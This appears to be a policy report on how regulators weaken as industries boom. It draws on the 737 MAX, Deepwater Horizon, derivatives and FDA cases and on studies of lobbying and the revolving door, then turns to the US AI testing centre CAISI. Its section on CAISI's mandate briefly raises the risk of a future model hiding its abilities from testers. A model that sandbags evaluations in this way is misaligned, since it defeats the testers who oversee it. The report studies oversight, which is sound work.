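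In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their notes, calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan, but Boeing's lawyers told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

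Staff also reported pressure in surveys. In November 2016, 39 percent of the authorised representatives who answered a Boeing survey said they had experienced undue pressure. In an FAA survey, 56 percent of the certification staff who replied thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety employees answered, and they did so after the crashes, when the unhappiest employees may have been the most likely to reply.

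It is unclear whether the FAA would have caught the fault if it had delegated less. The international panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. But Boeing might have withheld the simulator result from a larger FAA team too. The inspector general's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The trouble was that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

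Senior Republicans on the House committee took a similar view of the inspector general's earlier timeline, saying that the FAA had followed its process and that its assumptions needed another look, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020). However, complaints about the FAA's closeness to Boeing came from both parties. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the grounded aircraft fly again.

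### Deepwater drilling

The oil industry in the Gulf of Mexico grew by moving into deeper water. In 1995, wells in more than 1,000 feet of water produced roughly 150,000 barrels a day, according to government statistics. By 2009, they produced over a million, or about four-fifths of the Gulf's oil.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased out the seabed, collected the government's income from it and inspected the rigs. It had a dual mandate to promote the industry and keep it safe. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wrote in its report, *Deep Water* (2011), that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Leases and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, while safety inspections earned nothing and could slow drilling.

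According to the commission, the agency's budget was at its lowest in 1996, just as companies were expanding in deep water. An Interior Department review found that at the time of the spill, the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. In the Pacific it had one for every five. But many of the Gulf facilities were small platforms in shallow water, so the ratio is a poor measure of how closely the agency watched the deepwater rigs.

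The inspectors' lack of expertise was probably more serious. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that federal regulators had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). The commission's staff also criticised the inspectors' outdated training and closeness to the industry. Reilly's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said that the regulators had been "consistently outmatched", according to KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011). The commission recommended paying enough to attract first-rate technical staff.

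The agency kept its legal powers but often gave way when companies objected to new rules. It first considered requiring every operator to have a safety management programme in 1991. The industry preferred a voluntary arrangement, and the programmes were still voluntary when the Deepwater Horizon exploded 19 years later. Companies also argued that blowout preventers, the stacked valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, were more reliable than the rules assumed, and the agency halved the required frequency of pressure tests. Later studies raised doubts about whether the devices would work in deep water, but the agency did not change its rules on them.

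Politicians encouraged the industry too. In 1995, Congress exempted many new deepwater leases from royalties to promote drilling. In 2003, the White House opposed the agency's attempt to make companies report more warning signs, such as gas leaks. Staff in some offices also had personal ties to the industry. A month after the spill, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting and fishing trips from companies. One inspector had checked four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

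The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing a well for BP on 20 April 2010 when oil and gas burst up the well. The explosion killed 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf. The US commission that investigated mainly blamed "identifiable mistakes" by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, according to Process Engineering's *US final report* (2011). It also faulted the Interior Department for having too few qualified staff to inspect the operation, as Maclean's *'Bad management' caused Gulf spill* reported.

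The commission criticized the regulator most specifically for missing rules. Before leaving a well, a crew can reduce the pressure inside it to see whether the cement at the bottom keeps the oil and gas out. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to do it, and they contained little about testing the cement.

The lack of a rule probably mattered less than this suggests, because the crew did carry out the pressure test but misread the result. A rule that only required the test would therefore have changed nothing. Detailed instructions might have helped, but the industry had no agreed procedure either, and a regulator with outdated expertise would have had trouble writing one. More funding in the 1990s might have produced better experts, who might then have written better instructions, but both steps are speculative.

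The commission also thought the lack of a major accident before the spill gave the industry and the government a false sense of security. The House committee made the same point about Boeing and the FAA. In both cases, people may have paid less attention to safety because things had gone well for so long, even without pressure from the industry.

### Derivatives and the choice of supervisor

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. Banks mostly trade derivatives privately with one another and with large customers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, found that the face value of these private contracts rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at stake because it is only the sum used to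 calculate payments. But the contracts' market value also rose about sixfold, from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervised futures, which are standard derivatives traded on exchanges. In 1993, it exempted swaps, a type of private derivative, if the two parties had negotiated their own terms. But within a few years, most swaps used standard terms. Michael Greenberger, a former CFTC official, told the crisis inquiry that swaps had come to look like ordinary futures, according to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

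Brooksley Born's dispute over derivatives became public in May 1998, when the CFTC published a paper in which it asked whether the private market needed more supervision. The paper proposed no rules, but the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day because they feared it would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That September, 14 financial firms had to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions, from collapse. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC for several months from acting on private derivatives.

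In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most private derivatives beyond the CFTC's reach. The act also overrode gambling laws that states might have used against some of these contracts. The CFTC's staff fell by about a fifth between 1999 and 2007, to roughly 440 people, while trading on the futures exchanges it still supervised grew several times over. The CFTC therefore weakened both in absolute terms and relative to the market.

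The crisis inquiry reported that financial companies spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. But lobbying alone does not explain why three of the government's most senior financial officials opposed Born. *From bombs to boons*, an academic history of the decade before the Act, puts more weight on a change in ideas. People in government had thought of derivatives mainly as a source of danger, and came to think of them as a way to manage it. James Kwak's argument that regulators adopt the opinions of people they admire would fit this change well, as would the simpler explanation that the officials considered the evidence and made a mistake.

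Banks could also choose their supervisor, because changing their type of licence moved them to a different federal agency. Some of these agencies relied on fees from the banks they supervised, so they lost income when a bank left. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007, shortly before its mortgage business collapsed. The inquiry called the result "a race to the weakest supervisor". Large AI developers may have some of the same leverage if they can choose where to release a product or build a data centre, although they cannot change their supervisor by changing a licence.

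The inquiry's majority called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Its clearest example was the insurer AIG, which had sold an enormous number of credit default swaps, derivatives that pay out when a borrower defaults. No regulator had required AIG to set aside money for them. When mortgages went bad, it could not pay, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it. Derivatives also made banks less willing to lend, because nobody knew which banks faced losses on private contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. Gary Gensler, who had supported the 2000 Act as a Treasury official and led the CFTC by 2010, told the inquiry that "the financial regulatory system failed" (*Statement of Gary Gensler*, 2010).

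However, much of the majority's case was about regulators who did not use the powers they had. The Federal Reserve had been able to restrict reckless mortgage lending since 1994 but did little until 2008. It is also uncertain what the CFTC would have done about AIG. In 1998, derivatives based on risky mortgages barely existed, and Born's paper only asked questions. Rules on disclosure and collateral would probably have limited AIG's bets, but the inquiry could not show that the CFTC would have adopted them or kept them through the boom.

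The inquiry's membership is another reason for caution. Born, one of its ten commissioners, is described in Born (2013) as having warned about the dangers of unregulated derivatives, so she was helping to judge a dispute in which she had taken part. The six commissioners appointed by Democratic leaders endorsed the report, and the four appointed by Republican leaders dissented.

Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, blamed a worldwide credit bubble. They argued that American deregulation could not be the main cause, because several European countries with different laws and supervisors also had housing bubbles and failing banks. They also pointed out that within the United States, closely regulated companies got into trouble as well as lightly regulated ones. This objection is serious because it compares places with different rules, which the majority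 hardly did. It would be stronger if European supervision had stayed strict, but Dagher's history of financial booms suggests that supervision often loosened there too.

Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed government housing policy. He argued that federal targets for lending to poorer borrowers pushed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept weaker loans, and that the rest of the market followed. The majority replied with data on loans to borrowers with low credit scores. At the end of 2008, 6.2 percent of these loans at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were seriously overdue, compared with 28.3 percent of those that private firms had packaged into securities. This gap makes it hard to accept his explanation as the main one, although the two companies also lobbied heavily against stricter supervision and later needed a government rescue.

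### A drug regulator that held out

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also oversaw a fast-growing industry around 1960. Companies had brought out many new antibiotics, tranquillisers and other medicines since the Second World War, and the agency had only a few doctors to review them. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before.

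Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly declared Richardson-Merrell's application incomplete, and the 60 days started again each time the company sent more information. Early in 1961, she read a doctor's letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide, and she then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for approval. That November, doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application.

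Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey's refusal kept the drug off sale in the United States, but patients still received it because Richardson-Merrell had given more than two and a half million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and the law barely controlled such research. The FDA later counted 17 harmed children in the United States, some of whose mothers had taken tablets from the company's trials.

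The FDA and the FAA both had the power to approve products before sale, so who did the checking seems to better explain the difference from the 737 MAX. FDA staff read the company's evidence themselves, whereas Boeing's employees did most of the FAA's checks. Kelsey was also well qualified, as a doctor and pharmacologist who, during the war, had studied how pregnant rabbits and their embryos process quinine. Her superiors supported her. According to the House committee, FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft.

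Politics also helped. Congress had been increasing the FDA's budget since the mid-1950s, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding critical hearings on the drug industry since December 1959. In 1960, the hearings revealed that Henry Welch, the head of the FDA's antibiotics division, had earned $287,000 from medical journals that depended on drug companies' money. So the industry had influence in one part of the agency while another part resisted it. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that Kelsey was less of a lone heroine than the newspapers made her. FDA reviewers had become steadily more sceptical of companies' claims during the 1950s, before she joined them.

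### How far inquiries can be trusted

Official inquiries take place only after something has gone badly wrong. If regulators weakened in nine out of ten booming industries and this had no effect on safety, investigators would still find a weakened regulator in nine out of ten disasters. To tell whether weakness makes disasters more likely, researchers would also need to know how often regulators were just as weak and no disaster followed.

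In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Yet US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the death rate had fallen by 95 percent in two decades. The House committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so it could not compare Boeing with manufacturers that did as much of their own certification and had no such crashes. Heavy delegation may well be dangerous mainly when a company is also under severe time pressure.

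Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 2012, Boeing sent the FAA a list of 201 significant differences between the old 737 and the new one, with a brief mention of MCAS. Readers today know to look for MCAS, but an FAA engineer at the time had 200 other changes to consider. The best protection against this bias is evidence from before the disaster, such as the unions' 2017 letter or Born's 1998 paper. Even that evidence is selective, because people forget the many warnings that did not come true.

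The same problem affects the case of thalidomide. Kelsey became famous because the drug turned out to be harmful. If it had been harmless, her requests for more data would have looked like obstruction, and nobody would have held an inquiry into patients who suffered while waiting for a useful medicine. Statistical studies of review deadlines can take into account both the approval of harmful drugs and the delay of useful ones.

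These histories help show whether oversight of AI would weaken because the industry grows or because the government changes. Before all three American disasters, oversight weakened under presidents of both parties. The FAA introduced its new delegation programme under George W. Bush and delegated most of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing under Barack Obama. Bill Clinton signed the derivatives law, and the drilling regulator's troubles lasted from Ronald Reagan's presidency to Obama's. A single election cannot explain this pattern. Growth could, but so could the preference for lighter regulation that both parties had shown since the late 1970s, in industries that were booming and in others that were not.

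## Statistical studies of lobbying, staffing and enforcement

Official inquiries follow disasters, so they miss weak regulators whose industries had none. Economists can include those cases by comparing hundreds or thousands of companies. But companies that lobby differ from those that do not, and officials who leave for industry differ from those who stay, so simple comparisons can mislead. The more convincing studies use a fixed timetable, a deadline or a lottery that affected how regulators treated a company for reasons unrelated to the company.

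### Banks that lobby

The most direct evidence that lobbying softens enforcement comes from American banks. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert (2019) estimated that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied than against one that did not.

Lambert (2015), an earlier version of the paper, covers 11,115 banks from 1999 to 2012. In a typical year, federal regulators took severe action, such as ordering a bank to stop a dangerous practice, against only about 2 percent of banks. Lobbying banks were 0.8 percentage points less likely to face such action, after Lambert allowed for size, age and financial health. When he instead matched lobbying banks with similar banks that did not lobby, the difference was between 1.1 and 1.6 points. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, the estimate more than doubled. Only 360 banks lobbied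 at any time in those 14 years, so all of these results depend on a small group.

Banks that lobby might simply be the kind that regulators would leave alone anyway. To address this, Lambert used the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and its number of offices in 1998, which affect whether it lobbies but should not affect how regulators treat it. The result held, and it also held when he excluded the largest tenth of banks. But nobody can test directly whether regulators ignore these two factors, and they may well be gentler with a bank that has many branches. The study's main weakness is that examiners' ratings, which largely determine which banks face action, are confidential, so Lambert had to approximate them from published accounts.

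If lobbying does reduce enforcement, it may be because regulators are captured or because lobbyists give them useful information. Lambert tried to separate the two explanations by looking at how the banks performed. A bank that had truthfully persuaded its regulator that it was sound should have done at least as well as others. According to his summary for the Cato Institute, lobbying instead raised default risk by 12 percent and cut the return on assets by almost half. He concluded that capture fits better, but said he could not rule out that information played a part.

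Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, defended the information explanation. They argued that a company can use lobbying to show a regulator how much it would gain from breaking a rule and how much damage the violation would do. The regulator can then spend its limited time on companies where an investigation achieves more. This may benefit the public, even though the companies that lobby are treated more leniently. They were addressing an apparent problem with the explanation, which is that if lobbying helped companies escape punishment, wrongdoers would lobby the most, and a sensible regulator would investigate any company that lobbied.

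In a study of 173 large American bank groups, banks whose parent company lobbied were less likely to face enforcement than those whose parent did not if the group was well governed, but more likely to if it was badly governed. This is hard to explain if banks can simply buy leniency, because the badly governed ones would presumably have got some too. However, the study used governance as a stand-in for a bank's ability to manage risk, and a captured regulator might also find it easier to excuse a respectable bank.

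*Lobbying And Cartel Enforcement*, by Girard, Gnabo and Londoño van Rutten, compares companies that belonged to the same cartel and so had taken part in the same offence. Those that spent more on lobbying received smaller penalties. The results were consistent both with lobbying capturing regulators and with lobbying giving them information, but more strongly with the second.

Lobbying may also affect what companies do during a boom. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) studied American mortgage lenders between 2000 and 2007. Those that lobbied harder on mortgage issues made bigger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and expanded faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown quickly. Igan and colleagues also found that these lenders were more likely to be bailed out, and that their shares did unusually badly when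 Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout.

An earlier version of the study by Igan and colleagues included a check using lobbying on subjects unrelated to mortgages, and the findings held up. This makes it less likely that they arose only because companies that lobby are bolder in general. But a lender that already planned to make risky loans had the most reason to lobby about mortgages. The study therefore shows that lobbying and risky lending went together, but not that lobbying made regulators more lenient.

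### Two examiners for the same bank

A regulator that people accuse of leniency can reply that it happens to supervise better companies. With American banks, researchers can check. State and federal examiners take turns to inspect banks that hold a state licence, on a cycle of 12 or 18 months, as described in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same bank. The examiners alternate on a fixed timetable, so a bank cannot arrange for the gentler one to come in a bad year. Anything permanent about the bank, such as its location or its customers, affects both ratings equally, so federal examiners cannot look tougher only because they get worse banks.

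*Inconsistent Regulators* covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010. According to its published abstract, federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that when state examiners had been more lenient with a bank than federal examiners, that bank was more likely to get into severe distress later. At least some of the leniency therefore seems to have been a failure to deal with real problems, though tougher examiners are not necessarily better, since they might punish healthy banks.

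The rotation is much less useful for explaining why state examiners were gentler, because that requires comparing states, which differ in many ways at once. In a 2012 version, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture could explain some of the differences. By April 2013, they attributed the leniency to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as an explanation. The finding that state examiners were gentler deserves more trust than the explanation because only the explanation changed between versions.

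A state official who worries that downgrading a bank will reduce lending to local businesses may go easy on it even if no one lobbies. This is close to what Charles Lindblom described.

### Where regulators' staff go next

When an industry booms, it can offer regulators' staff better jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector in good times. The data came from more than 35,000 CVs on a professional networking website, according to Cochrane (2014).

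Regulators have also found it harder over time to keep staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reported that 88 percent of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Booms cannot explain all of the decline in retention, because the 2008 group left during and after a banking crisis. Still, the study shows how a regulator can lose skilled people in a boom even if nobody cuts its budget.

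Critics of the revolving door usually fear that officials go easy on companies in exchange for jobs. If this were common, more officials would probably leave for industry when enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues found that both departures and hiring were higher when enforcement was intense. They suggested that companies pay for knowledge of the rules, which staff acquire by enforcing them. However, the study relies on CVs posted online, which probably overrepresent people who want a new job. It also compares states and periods, so it cannot show whether a particular official did a bank a favour.

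deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, followed individual lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on civil cases about misleading company accounts. An early version covered 336 lawyers between 1990 and 2007, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive than their colleagues. They were more likely to name chief executives as defendants, for example, or to refer cases to the Justice Department.

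The study includes only cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt That Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that former SEC employees often contacted the agency long before that stage. The data would not include a case that a lawyer quietly dropped as a favour. Cox and Thomas (2019) wrote in *Revolving Elites* that research on whether the revolving door had weakened the SEC was inconclusive.

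Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found much clearer signs of favouritism among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. According to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, they studied over 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, and they had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

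A law firm may have hired a patent examiner who had been lenient towards it because the two had similar views on what deserves a patent. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other law firms near the one that did the hiring, since an examiner who wants to live in a certain city has a reason to please all the firms there. They explained in a summary for the Cato Institute that examiners were lenient towards these neighbours too, even though the neighbours never hired them. Friendships between examiners and the city's law firms could produce the same pattern, but the patents also seem to have been worse, as later inventors cited them less often.

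*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* reports in its abstract that the favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring patent examiners, and weaker in recessions. This is some of the best evidence that a boom in an industry can make its regulators more lenient. Firms that had hired at least one former examiner submitted nearly 30 percent of patent applications, so the finding concerns a large part of the patent system.

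SEC lawyers and patent examiners probably behave differently because their future employers value different things. Firms that defend companies in court want skilled litigators, so a lawyer can impress them by winning hard cases for the SEC, whereas firms that apply for patents benefit directly when an examiner grants one. Patent examiners also make many small decisions that few outsiders check, while a weak performance in court is public.

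The number of people who move between a regulator and an industry is weak evidence of capture, because companies also hire more former regulators in response to stricter regulation. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* estimated that such appointments increased by between 10.3 and 28.9 percent when the rules affecting a company tightened by one standard deviation.

### Deadlines and stretched staff

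Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's drug reviews. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008) explained that, in return, the FDA had to act on 90 percent of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts. Congress shortened the limit to 10 months in 1997. Approvals soon bunched in the two months before the deadline.

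Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn used the FDA's drug-review deadlines to study whether haste affects safety in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). The deadlines have no medical meaning, so drugs approved just before them should, on average, be about as safe as drugs approved at other times. If they turn out to be less safe, haste is a likely cause. In the study's first figures, the FDA later withdrew drugs approved just before the deadline, or required serious safety warnings for them, at four to five times the rate for other drugs, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*.

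The FDA challenged the data, and Carpenter admitted that the study contained mistakes but said that the FDA's records did too. He published corrected numbers and stood by his conclusion. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent, or about 13 drugs, later had severe safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. With so few cases, a rough calculation suggests that the underlying rate could be anywhere between 9 and 24 percent, so the fourfold or fivefold figure is too uncertain to use.

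The deadline also rules out fewer alternative explanations than the bank rotation does, because the FDA's staff choose when to approve a drug. Difficult applications take longer, so they may be more likely to be approved just before the deadline, and difficult drugs may be more dangerous even after an unhurried review. The researchers compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved after it, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

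Regulators can also run short of staff time when the companies they oversee need more attention. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) examined how the Federal Reserve's supervisors divided their working hours among banks. They built a mathematical model of how supervisors choose where to spend time and fitted it to the recorded hours. They found that more supervision made banks significantly less risky, and that large banks needed fewer hours relative to their size than small ones.

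Eisenbach (2016) reported that when troubled banks needed extra supervisory hours, supervisors took those hours from small banks, not large ones. After 2008, the Federal Reserve moved more of its effort to the largest banks. According to the study's model, this shift made banks riskier on average, though it may still have been the right choice because the failure of a huge bank harms many others. Supervisory hours were not assigned at random, so the estimated size of these effects depends on whether the model describes supervisors' choices correctly. Still, the study gives evidence of a harm from relative weakening that budget figures would not show. A regulator with too little time may keep watching the most prominent companies properly while problems grow elsewhere.

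### Inspections by lottery

Weaker oversight matters mainly if stronger oversight prevents harm. The best evidence that it does comes from workplace safety in California, where the regulator randomly selected some workplaces for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the selected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

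Random selection solves a problem that affects most studies of inspections. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident. Injuries would probably fall after a bad year even without a visit, so the fall could be wrongly attributed to the inspection. With random selection, the choice of workplace does not depend on its recent accidents or its managers' attitude to safety. The inspected and uninspected groups can still differ in these ways by chance, but large differences are unlikely with hundreds of workplaces in each.

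Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries did, so the improvement was probably not limited to minor injuries. This matters because a company that had just been inspected might stop reporting small cuts and bruises, but would find it harder to hide a serious accident.

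The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the companies' survival. A study of this size could miss a small job loss, but the result is evidence against the claim that inspections do serious economic damage. The study looked at single inspections in ordinary workplaces, so it does not show what happens to safety when a government doubles or halves an agency's budget.

### Growth, elections and later enforcement

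None of these studies measures whether regulators of fast-growing industries end up with less money or bring fewer cases. The studies of bank regulators' CVs and patent data come closest, because both show staff behaving differently in good economic times, but neither tracks the agency's budget or powers.

Recent figures from the SEC suggest that a change of government can affect enforcement more quickly than commercial growth does. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025) reports that in the fiscal year ending September 2025, the agency began a record number of actions against public companies in the first quarter, under Gary Gensler, and a record low number in the second half. Settlement payments fell by 45 percent. Donald Trump took office in January, and Paul Atkins replaced Gensler as the permanent chair. Companies' conduct is very unlikely to have improved enough in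 a few months to explain the drop in actions.

The contrast probably exaggerates the lasting change. An outgoing chair has a reason to finish cases before leaving, and a new one needs time to start others. The figures are also only case counts, with no comparison group. But we would expect this timing if elections drive enforcement, and gradual growth in the regulated companies would not easily explain it.

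### What carries over to AI

Researchers could not repeat most of these studies for frontier AI, because there are too few developers. If a regulator oversaw ten developers for ten years and took severe action against 2 percent of them a year, the rate for bank regulators, it would take about two actions in total. If lobbying reduced that by as much as Lambert estimated, it would take about one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Testing institutes do not issue orders that researchers could count.

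A comparison like the bank examiners' rotation would still be possible. CAISI and UK AISI could each test the same models, with the same access and for the same amount of time, and then compare their findings. The vulnerabilities listed in the documents that developers published with their 2026 models do not allow a fair comparison. Developers agree separately with each institute on what it may examine, so differences in access, or in what the developers chose to publish, could explain the gap that Transformer reported in UK AISI's favour.

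The research on careers applies more easily to AI oversight, because it concerns what staff want from their next job. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model demonstrates a skill that developers will pay for, as SEC lawyers do when they win cases. An official who decides whether a model may go on sale would be more like a patent examiner, and might be tempted to please a future employer. Giving a testing institute the power to block releases could therefore make it more dangerous for its staff to move into industry. With or without that power, AI companies can hire away its best people during a boom.

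Deadlines may matter too. When an institute tests a model shortly before release, the developer's launch date can limit the work much as the FDA's deadline did. The institute may have to stop before it has examined all its concerns, and unlike the FDA, it cannot refuse approval if it needs more time.

Random inspections would be more practical for the many companies that use AI than for the few that develop frontier models. For instance, an authority could randomly select employers that use hiring software, check the software for discrimination, and compare later outcomes with those at employers it had not checked. California's researchers could count injuries, which happen often and which companies already had to record. Discrimination by software is harder to count because many of the people it rejects never find out why. Catastrophic accidents involving frontier models might happen once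 or never, so researchers would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many dangerous flaws developers fix before release.

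## The US government's AI testing centre: budget, staff, mandate and independence

CAISI is the only body the US government has set up specifically to test frontier models. Congress has given it $10 million a year under two presidents. Since June 2025, the Trump administration has rewritten its mandate, removed one of its directors and stopped it from publishing evaluations. In June 2026 the government used export controls against two commercial AI models, which it had never done before, and CAISI had little influence on the decision.

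### A narrower mandate

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its job was to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers a place to study new risks and known harms. NIST later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing test results and that not every frontier developer signed one.

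Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models by voluntary agreement, but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

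This weakened CAISI's ability to detect harm only modestly. It continued testing for cyberattacks and weapons, work that an outside group would struggle to replace because much of the information is sensitive. Known harms such as deepfakes were largely dropped. It is less clear whether CAISI still covers risks that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future model that hides its abilities from testers. The new wording could exclude them, but Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in 2026.

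CAISI's new dual mandate is more worrying. Lutnick wanted it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and a tester who helps promote a product has a reason to judge it leniently. The drilling regulator before the Deepwater Horizon spill had a stronger version of this conflict, because it collected billions of dollars from leases and royalties. CAISI collects nothing from AI companies, so the pressure on it would have to come from politicians.

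The second name change, to CAISSI, seems to matter much less. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, now has the same term in its heading. The centre's new name follows the new terminology, and there is little reason to think its duties changed.

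### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget was already $10 million under Biden, so the change of president does not explain why it stayed flat.

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing. NIST's overall budget would fall by 53.8 percent. About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added the year before, but quantum and biological research would also shrink. AI testing was therefore one of the few parts of the agency that the administration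 wanted to expand. The request describes the extra money partly as a way to secure American "marketplace dominance", so the dual mandate applies to the new funds too.

A budget request provides no money until Congress acts on it. In November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, an Associated Press story on ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

Congress has also considered giving CAISI a statutory basis. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate law.

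Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer adds that a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

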